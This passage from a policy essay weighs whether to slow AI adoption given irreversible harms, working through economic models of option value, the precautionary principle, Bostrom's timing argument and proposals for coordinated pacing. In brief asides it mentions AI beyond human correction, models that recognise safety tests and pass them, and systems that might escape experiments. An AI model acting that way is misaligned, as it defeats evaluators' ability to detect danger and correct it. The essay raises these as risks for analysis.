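| Lost earnings | Compensation or good new jobs, from governments and employers | Ten years for young graduates; 20 or more for long-serving workers | Years of career, some health | Decades of earnings records, mostly from before AI |
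| Published weights | Deleting every copy, which nobody can do | Until defences make the model harmless | Whatever people used it to destroy | Copying well documented; resulting harm not measured |
| Lost skills | Retraining, by anyone who still has the skill | Months, or a generation if no teachers remain | Mistakes made in the meantime | One short observational study of doctors |
| Entrenched power | Elections, strikes or revolt, if these still work | Possibly generations | Rights and lives under the regime | Theory and disputed comparisons with oil states |
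| AI beyond correction | Shutting down every copy, perhaps by nobody | Unknown | Possibly everything | Theory and contrived tests |

Except for deaths, the mechanisms with the weakest evidence could do the most damage. This is partly unavoidable, because researchers can study lost earnings in millions of workers, but nobody can observe a permanent loss of human control and then report how often it happens. The ranking therefore reflects the evidence for each mechanism and is a poor guide to its importance.

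### Reversal at a price, and changes worth keeping

People can arguably reverse nearly any social change if they pay enough. Sunstein partly agrees, since even a lost forest can grow back, and he suggests asking how much reversal would cost instead of whether it is possible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that advanced AI might undo changes that once seemed irreversible.

Undoing a harm usually gets harder with time, as Collingridge warned. A city that replaces 100 clerks with software can rehire most of them the next month. Ten years later it would have to train new clerks, write new procedures and perhaps pay to end a contract. The people who want a change reversed may also lack the means to reverse it, which is the main worry about entrenched power. And reversal can come too late for those affected. Communist rule in Russia ended after 74 years, so many people lived their whole lives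 under it.

Beneficial changes can be irreversible too. One example is the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Pols, Brunner and colleagues found that environmental researchers use "irreversible" to express value judgements as well as to describe facts. That can mislead readers into treating any lasting change as damage. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but it doesn't make a trivial harm serious. Sunstein gives the example of removing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but hardly deserves special precautions.

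People sometimes give up flexibility on purpose, as when they adopt a constitution that later majorities cannot easily change. Precautions against AI can also do irreversible harm, for example if they delay a treatment and a patient dies. People often disagree about whether a lasting change caused by AI would be good. Someone who trusts AI to make better decisions than politicians might welcome a permanent transfer of power to it, but if they were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

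## Economic models of when to wait

Waiting can be worthwhile when a decision would be permanent and people will know more later. Economists have tried to calculate how much waiting is worth, first for developing wild land and more recently for AI. Their answers for AI differ widely, mainly because they assume different things about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

### The value of keeping a choice open

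In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry showed that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits can mislead when a decision is irreversible, because it leaves out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The numbers in this example come from *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013). Suppose a city can pay £1 million, which it cannot recover, for a new AI system to run its benefits office. The system is equally likely to save £4 million or nothing. Its average saving is therefore £2 million, so buying it now is worth £1 million on average after subtracting the cost. By the usual rule, the city should buy.

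Suppose that within a year other cities' results will show whether the system works. If the city waits, it can buy only if the system works, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining £3 million. That is worth £1.5 million next year, or £1.35 million today if the city values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Waiting is therefore worth £350,000 more than buying now, even though buying now already looked like a good investment. If the city valued next year's money at less than two-thirds of this year's, buying now would be better.

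Waiting would be worth only £900,000 if the city learned nothing in the meantime. The other £450,000 comes from learning, and this is the amount that Arrow and Fisher had in mind. It can never be negative. If $A$ and $B$ are the uncertain results of two choices, then

$$E[\max(A,B)] \ge \max(E[A],E[B])$$

where $E$ means the average over everything that might happen. Someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the same choice they would have made beforehand, so on average they do at least as well. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, emphasised that this does not depend on a dislike of risk. The city in the example cares only about averages.

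People seem to behave roughly as the theory implies. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that people who expected more information before their next choice kept more options open. This effect has exceptions when people choose how much to invest instead of whether to invest. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had thought, but it fails if people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from one period to the next.

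The OECD points out that uncertainty and irreversibility create option value only if there is also a chance to learn more. This is a problem for the argument that society should wait because nobody can know what AI will do. If nobody could ever find out, waiting would teach society nothing, and the case for it would have to rest on something other than option value.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to AI. They modeled an economy with many sectors, where each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or causing mass unemployment. If this discovery, which they call a disaster, occurs, every sector that has switched would like to switch back, but each has a probability $\eta$ of being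 unable to. For instance, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

In this model people learn by waiting. If the technology is harmful, the disaster arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, however many sectors are using it. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety. If $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is harmful, it changes over time according to

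$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

Acemoglu and Lensman set $\lambda$ at 0.05, so the damage from a harmful technology would take 20 years on average to appear. They started $\mu$, the probability that the technology is harmful, at 20%. If no damage appears, $\mu$ falls to 8.4% after 20 years and to 3.3% after 40.

A sector should switch when what it gains this year exceeds the loss it risks by switching. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

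$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(d-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates, and $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The damage after a disaster is $d$ times the new technology's output. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage would exceed the new technology's output.

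Acemoglu and Lensman chose a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. In a sector where the damage would be twice the output, the new technology would produce £112.70 in year 20 for every £100 the old one produced. Switching then would gain the sector £12.70 but carry an expected loss of £27.50, so it should wait. By year 30, the gain would be £19.70 and the expected loss £17.90. The best time to switch is around year 29.

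They assumed that damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. The least dangerous sectors switch first. Solving the condition for every sector gives the following timetable, provided no disaster occurs.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Share of sectors by year 20 | 3% | 5% |
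| Share of sectors by year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| All sectors have adopted | About year 43 | About year 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman give the values in the last row as about 40 and almost 60 years. In the model, at 2.6% growth, no sector should use the technology for the first 18 years. People have adopted generative AI far faster than that, but the model is about whole sectors that might not be able to stop using the technology, while an adult who sometimes uses a chatbot can easily stop.

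### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

In the table, when growth is faster, the first sectors adopt the technology earlier, but the rest wait longer. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the longer wait. Damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so the damage grows faster too. And when output is growing quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay at the start loses only a small part of the total.

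The discount rate makes these effects very strong. If society discounts at 4%, a loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth $1/(0.04-0.026)$, or about 71 times its current yearly size. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, it is worth 500 times its current yearly size, so getting stuck with the harm is about seven times as bad. As growth approaches 4%, the best level of adoption falls to zero. At 4% or above, the sums become infinite and the model no longer gives an answer.

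This makes the headline result fragile. With a discount rate of 5% and everything else unchanged, the same condition gives full adoption after about 36 years at 2.6% growth and about 32 years at 3.8%, so faster growth brings full adoption sooner. The mathematical result that faster growth reduces adoption after some critical date still holds, but at the higher discount rate every sector has already adopted by then. Economists disagree about discount rates by much more than one percentage point, so the claim that rapid progress justifies slower adoption is best treated as a possibility.

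In the version published the following year, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) kept the same calibration and timetable but limited the claim to large damages. They showed that faster growth should speed up adoption if the damage would be smaller than the sector's output. If the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it is large still lengthens the best delay. They also called the typical adoption path convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

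Companies would not follow this path voluntarily, because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a company bears only the square root of the damage, measured relative to its output, so if the damage is four times its output, it bears only twice its output. At 2.6% growth, companies in this example would all have adopted by about year 31, some 12 years too early. Companies can also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, which gives it a reason to adopt early when society would want it to adopt late.

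A separate tax rate for each sector could correct both the speed and the order of adoption, but a regulator would have to know the damage in each sector. A single tax rate can slow adoption but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting the others decide freely whether to adopt it. The regulator would then need to know only roughly which uses are the most dangerous, which is much easier than putting a price on the harm.

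### Learning by doing

Much of what people know about AI's effects has come from using it, as in the study of the call-centre assistant. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed how much this changes the calculation of when to wait. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, had similarly argued about genetically modified organisms that the usual reason for waiting can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information.

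Gans's model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit $b$ if everyone adopts it, and proportionately less if fewer people do. With probability $\mu$ it also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. Benefits and damage in the second period count for $\delta$ times as much as those in the first. If AI is harmful and a share $x$ of society adopts it in the first period, society discovers the harm with probability $x$, so it can't discover the harm without some adoption and is certain to discover it only if everyone adopts AI.

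Suppose first that people can abandon AI if it proves harmful. Adopting it fully at the start is worth

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

which is the expected result of the early period plus the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe. This is positive when

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

Suppose the benefit $b$ is 1, the harm $d$ is 5 and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 20%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 32%. Between those figures, society expects to lose in the early period, but adoption is still worthwhile because it reveals whether the technology is harmful. Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator of the threshold formula, but its payoffs give a plus, which is used here.

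If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts early is committed for both periods, though the others can stay out if harm comes to light. As long as everyone else would join when no harm appears, the expected value is

$$(x+\delta)(b-\mu d) + \delta\mu(d-b)x(1-x)$$

The first term is the value of adopting a share $x$ now and everything later. The other term is the value of learning. With probability $\mu x$, early use reveals a harm, and this saves the remaining share, $1-x$, from a net loss of $d-b$ each. The value of learning is zero if nobody adopts, because nobody finds anything out. It is also zero if everybody adopts, because nobody is left to benefit from the discovery. The best share is

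$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-\mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)}$$

with a maximum of 1. One must then check that this is better than never adopting at all, which is worth zero.

| Chance of harm | Nobody can learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt 73% |
| 21% | Adopt nothing | Adopt fully | Adopt 47% |
| 25% | Adopt nothing | Adopt fully | Adopt nothing |

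Irreversible adoption stops being worthwhile at a probability of about 23%. At 25%, the formula gives a best share of 36%, but that share would be worth −0.11, so it is better not to start. The chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious at 15% and a pessimist bolder at 21%.

Gans compared this with what he calls lab learning, in which research can reveal the harm even if nobody adopts. In the irreversible case with a 15% chance of harm, the best policy is to adopt nothing until the results are in if research has a better than 46% chance of revealing any harm during the early period. If that chance is lower, the best policy is to adopt fully at once. So two people who agree on the probability of harm, the damage and the benefits can still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how likely research is to reveal the harm.

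The choice between the two assumptions should depend on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a poison, and it would be dangerous to learn that from experience instead. Gans argues that laboratories are much worse at revealing effects that depend on how people respond. No test before release could show, for example, whether a chatbot that made homework pointless and demotivated students would then lead schools to teach better.

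Wider use of AI leaves researchers with fewer non-users for comparison, which can make harm harder to detect. Gans's model of learning by doing leaves this out and assumes that wider use always makes detection easier. If towns adopt AI at random and researchers compare the exam results of users and non-users, the amount of information is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of towns using AI. The comparison is only about a fifth as informative when 95% of towns use AI as when half do. For harms detected this way, rapid full adoption would reduce the evidence it was meant to produce.

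This favours a partial rollout over both a ban and an unrestricted release. Gans gave similar advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) proposed a formal version in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight on sale or must undergo a limited trial, and after a trial decides whether to release or withdraw it. They found that taxes on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs.

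In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans also analysed competing technologies and found that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because companies then account for possible harm while still using what they learn. This works only if courts can connect the harm to the company, which they could hardly do when the harm is a job that an employer never advertised.

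### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. Each year, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, which could mean developing it further or deploying it more widely, and it can never scale back down. Everyone learns as the technology grows and as time passes, and the two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used a product and enough years have passed, as happened with asbestos.

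The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to expand, because it gains more than society if things go well or loses less if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy that gives society the most in the worst case, across everything the company might know and want.

The answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator sets each year according to the evidence so far. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays no special tax. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

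For example, suppose each user of an AI product brings society a gain of 1 if the product is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, while the company gains 1 if it is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. The company will therefore expand as long as the chance of harm is below 50%, but society loses on average once the chance is above 25%. The regulator thinks the chance is 20%, so it expects society to gain 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, per user. It limits the product to a million users this year because next year's evidence might suggest that the product is harmful.

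The company then does its own research. Suppose it is equally likely to find that the product is certainly safe or that the chance of harm is 40%. It expands to the limit in both cases. Society gains 1 per user in the safe case and loses 0.6 in the other, so it still gains 0.2 on average, as the regulator had expected. Suppose instead that the company has an 80% chance of finding a risk of 10% and a 20% chance of finding a risk of 60%. At 60% even the company wants to stop, which benefits society, and the average gain rises to 0.48 per permitted user. The company holds back only when expanding would hurt its own interests, and by then society has an even stronger reason to hold back. The company's private knowledge can therefore raise society's average gain above what the regulator expected, but cannot lower it.

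A tax without a cap provides no such guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) called the danger weak optimism in *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper that covered only learning by doing. A company keeps finding just enough good news to continue, though society would stop if it knew the same facts. There is no limit to how bad the result can be. The company may be honest, since each year without apparent harm is some evidence of safety.

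Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because companies that expect a government to withdraw a threat will plan accordingly.

The guarantee covers the worst case for what the company knows and wants, but not for how harmful AI might be. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger, and if that estimate is wrong, the cap will be wrong too. Someone must also measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, which would be very hard for a model with published weights. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that they have not settled where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

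### Was the call for a pause premature?

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the call "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

The point about learning is persuasive, because nobody in 2023 could have discovered how models that did not yet exist would behave when they suspected they were being tested. People would have learned very little by only waiting six months. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, six months without harm would lower the estimated chance of harm from 20% to 19.6%.

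But the signatories wanted companies to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, which is a different reason to slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for it in an extension of their model, in which a harmful technology can become safe as people develop defences and institutions, and this takes longer if the technology is already in wide use. Waiting then gives people time to reduce the harm as well as to learn about it. How much a pause in 2023 would have achieved depends on how people would have used it, which no evidence about the harm since then can settle.

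The lack of significant harm so far is also weak evidence about future harm. On the same assumptions as before, three years without significant harm would lower a 20% chance of harm only to about 18%. Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper is dated 2 June 2026, before the Medicare breach and before the year's other hacking incidents came to light. Those incidents did little known damage, so they don't refute the claim that AI had caused no significant harm, but they are relevant to the chance of later harm, which a speed limit is meant to guard against.

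### What the models assume

| Model | How people learn about harm | Can people switch back? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Each sector may be unable to | Start late, then accelerate |
| Gans | By doing, compared with lab learning | Both cases | Often adopt early, but only partly if adoption is irreversible |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways | No | Cap the scale and move the cap with the evidence |

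All three models start with a probability that the technology is harmful, which is exactly what people disagree about. Acemoglu and Lensman took theirs from a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. Their timetable depends heavily on this figure. At 2.6% growth, starting from a 2% chance of harm brings full adoption in about 14 years instead of 43, and starting from 50% delays it to about 64. Forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe vary at least as widely. The timetable is therefore useful for seeing what follows from a given belief about the risk, but it can't tell a government which year to choose. (*A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* reworks the theory without probabilities, by comparing only worst outcomes.)

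The models also mostly treat harm as one fact that people eventually discover. The main difficulty is that many of the harms in question, such as a gradual fall in hiring, never show up as a distinct event. Damage can build up in a year without a disaster, so people who take the lack of a disaster as a sign of safety will become too confident. Treating harm as one fact matters less, since Acemoglu and Lensman showed that their results would be the same if each sector had its own separate disaster.

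Delayed harms cause the same mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman's equation assumes that a harmful technology's damage can appear in any year, including the first. If the damage could not appear for 20 years, as with some of the cancers from asbestos, then 20 years without visible damage would be no evidence of safety, and the right estimate would still be 20%, not 8.4%.

Missed harms can also reverse Gans's conclusions. In his model, full adoption reveals every harm by the end of the early period. If it revealed only half of them, the highest probability of harm at which reversible adoption is worthwhile would drop from 32% to just under 25%, so at 25% the best policy would change from adopting fully to adopting nothing. If full adoption revealed every harm but a false alarm gave a safe technology a 30% chance of being abandoned, the limit would fall only to 29%. Missed harms therefore weaken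 the case for learning by doing more than false alarms do, which is a reason to collect data before a product spreads.

In Gans's model, the value of being able to switch back depends less on the probability of harm than the best irreversible policy does. This value is the difference between the value of the best reversible policy and that of the best irreversible one. With the numbers in the table above, it is 0.50 at a 15% chance of harm, 0.54 at 21% and 0.43 at 25%, where 1 is the benefit from one period of full adoption. Over the same range, the best irreversible policy changes from adopting 73% to adopting nothing.

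This partly answers Croy's objection to Collingridge, that nobody can justify spending on flexibility without predicting the mistakes it will correct. A government needs some idea of the risk and of how large the damage would be compared with the benefit, but it may not need precise estimates to decide that keeping paper records, trained staff or a second supplier is worth the money.

Preparing for the damage can have a similar effect. Gans suggests spending on social security, education and defences against cyberattacks before anyone knows whether AI will cause the harms these measures guard against. In his model, if such measures reduced the damage from 5 to 3, the best irreversible policy at a 25% chance of harm would change from no adoption to 78% adoption. Being able to limit a harm reduces the need to foresee it, but only if people prepare for the right harm.

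## Whether not knowing is a reason for caution

Not knowing how much damage AI will do is not, on its own, a reason for society to go slowly, though people who say nobody can know often conclude that it is. If nobody can know the damage, nobody can be sure of the benefits either, and ignorance of both gives no more reason to slow down than to speed up.

The argument needs three more premises. The worst outcomes must be much worse than the losses from delay. People must use the extra time to learn something or prepare. And somebody must be able to bring about the delay. A government could be right that a product might do terrible harm and still gain nothing from a year's delay if nobody used the year for research or a foreign company released the same product a month later.

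### What the precautionary principle adds

The most influential wording of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's 2025 law article, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

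This weak version of the precautionary principle stops opponents from demanding proof before anyone acts, which would have helped with lead and asbestos. But someone who relies on it still has to show that the threat is serious, that the proposed measure would reduce it, and that the cost is reasonable.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities "should not proceed" unless people fully understand their potential harm. Under a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

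Cass Sunstein objected in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Suppose a health ministry must decide whether doctors may use AI to examine patients for bowel cancer. Doctors who rely on it might lose their skill and miss cancers, so the ministry may not allow it. Doctors without it might miss other cancers, so the ministry may not ban it either. A trial in half the hospitals would expose some patients to each danger, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thought people usually fail to notice this because they overlook the dangers of going without the new technology.

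Sunstein accepted precaution against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. He favoured a large margin of safety against them, even without much evidence that the harm is likely, as long as regulators choose the cheapest way to provide it. He called this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

Druzin and colleagues apply the principle to human extinction by AI, but it may not fit, for two reasons. Forecasters do assign probabilities to AI catastrophes, though their figures differ enormously, and Kaplan and Garrick hold that some probability always fits the evidence. The principle also gives clear advice only when one course risks catastrophe and the other does not. If slower AI left the world more exposed to pandemics or war, the principle would again fail to tell us which course to take.

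Druzin and colleagues go further than Sunstein and argue that international law already obliges states to act. They argue that precaution has spread from environmental law to public health and product safety, so it can cover AI. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language software, more than a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues consider this enough to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They also tie precaution to the right to life, which they say requires governments to control private companies as well as their own agencies. This helps in practice because human rights courts can hear complaints about AI, while it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over precaution alone.

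Lawyers dispute whether precaution is a general principle of law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat it as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden lacks enough international support, but they still want it reversed for AI developers, who in their view should fully understand a product's dangers before selling it. Taken literally, this requirement would ban most AI indefinitely, because people discover some effects only by using a product.

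A more modest legal reading, in which precaution permits states to restrict a technology but does not oblige them to, is easier to defend. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted AI could try the same defence against a trade complaint.

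### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. He has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could destroy humanity, and his case against long delays takes that danger into account.

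His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40$$

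This holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33%, because $1 - 40/60 \approx 0.33$.

Hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asked how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the danger. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected loss than it causes through ordinary deaths. He assumes a 1 in 40 yearly chance of dying before the launch. If the risk of extinction starts at 20%, a year's wait must therefore lower it to about 18%. The best delays are longest when the initial risk is very high and research makes slow but real progress. If research is fast, a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting only adds deaths, though at extreme risk the best choice is never to launch.

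The 1-in-40 figure overstates the harm of short delays. A death toll of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population, which is less than a third of the rate Bostrom assumes. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and a constant yearly rate counts many of those deaths too early. At the actual death rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 20% to about 19.5%.

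A larger limitation is that the calculation counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. People alive today also have conflicting interests, because the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait longer for a safer one.

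The harm from a delay also depends on what is delayed. Bostrom says that if medical progress without superintelligence were about to slow ageing by 90%, a wait of 50 years might make sense, because most people would live to see it end. A policy that held back the most general systems but allowed specialised medical AI would therefore lead to fewer deaths than a ban on both. Bostrom's argument is strong against stopping AI research for decades, but weak against delaying one chatbot's release by a month.

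David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued against testing models before release, saying it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same rules. A columnist for Fortune (2026) replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair answer about queues, but it doesn't address the concern about China, because restaurants don't compete with foreign rivals for military advantage.

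### What people would do with the extra time

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In the economic models, waiting means that society delays using a technology, whereas in the evidence dilemma it means that governments delay regulating it while people go on using it. People who want to delay use and people who want to delay regulation can therefore both appeal to the need to learn more, and we can't decide between them just by pointing to what we don't know.

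Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposed that companies adopt rough safety rules before the evidence is complete and keep revising them, much as they release early versions of their products. He thought research on AI's risks could easily take decades to mature. His main example was the if-then commitment, in which a company promises to apply particular safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. The company doesn't have to predict when the ability will appear to make such a commitment.

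Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework for judging dangerous models, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is the kind of revision Karnofsky had in mind when he suggested that critics check how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Critics also need to check whether the new rules are stricter or looser. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which writes such rules for itself.

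How much people learn also depends on when they pause. Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once a very capable system exists but before its developer deploys it widely, because researchers can then examine the system itself and use it in their work. A pause that comes too early may achieve so little that people refuse to pause again when it matters.

Bostrom modelled this kind of testing. In his model, people start out thinking that the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20% and a second lowers it to about 12%. Even tests this crude would be worth waiting for, but they would be useless if dangerous systems recognised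 them and always passed.

Time can also be useful without new knowledge, if people spend it on preparation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts in the MIT survey put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from misaligned AI at about 17%, or 9% with practical precautions. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate fell from about 22% to 12%. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that experts who disagree about the danger still expect preparation to reduce it substantially. They did not expect preparation to remove the danger, since the estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

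Preparing for unknown harms may not require delaying AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and alert staff offer better protection than restrictions on the model. They also warn that if governments confine powerful AI to a few companies, everyone will depend on those companies' security. They expect AI to change society slowly because institutions take a long time to reorganise their work, which would leave time to adapt.

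Resilience measures such as trained staff, backups and unemployment benefits help against many harms that nobody has predicted. But they work by repairing damage or limiting its spread, so they help much less against deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Resilience also takes time to build. Hospitals need years to train staff, and if AI spreads faster than that, some delay may be needed for resilience to work.

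Gans accepts that time to learn is valuable, but argues that society should use it to run small experiments instead of pausing. This is good advice for school software, which a few towns could try first, but not for an AI system that might escape from the experiment.

### Whether anyone can slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the world may be no safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem. By September 2026 many of their leaders agreed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

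In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter arguing that companies may be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with outside support.

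This is a careful way to argue from ignorance, because it needs only weaker versions of the three premises. The signatories had to show only that there was a reasonable chance slowing down would become worthwhile, and that the means to do it would cost little to build. They did not have to show that AI is already too dangerous or that a pause today would teach anyone much. They were asking for what economists call option value.

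On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a way to build such a brake in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises its three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then try to extend the agreement to authoritarian countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing is needed and promised to let evaluators in.

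American antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly looks much like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety would attract regulators' scrutiny. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised in June. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

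Opponents see those endorsements as a bad sign. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would protect large companies from newcomers that cannot afford regulation. The objection is serious because a cartel and a safety agreement could involve the same conduct. But it is a better argument for having a public authority set the limits than for having no limits, since companies that write their own limits can choose the ones that hurt their rivals most.

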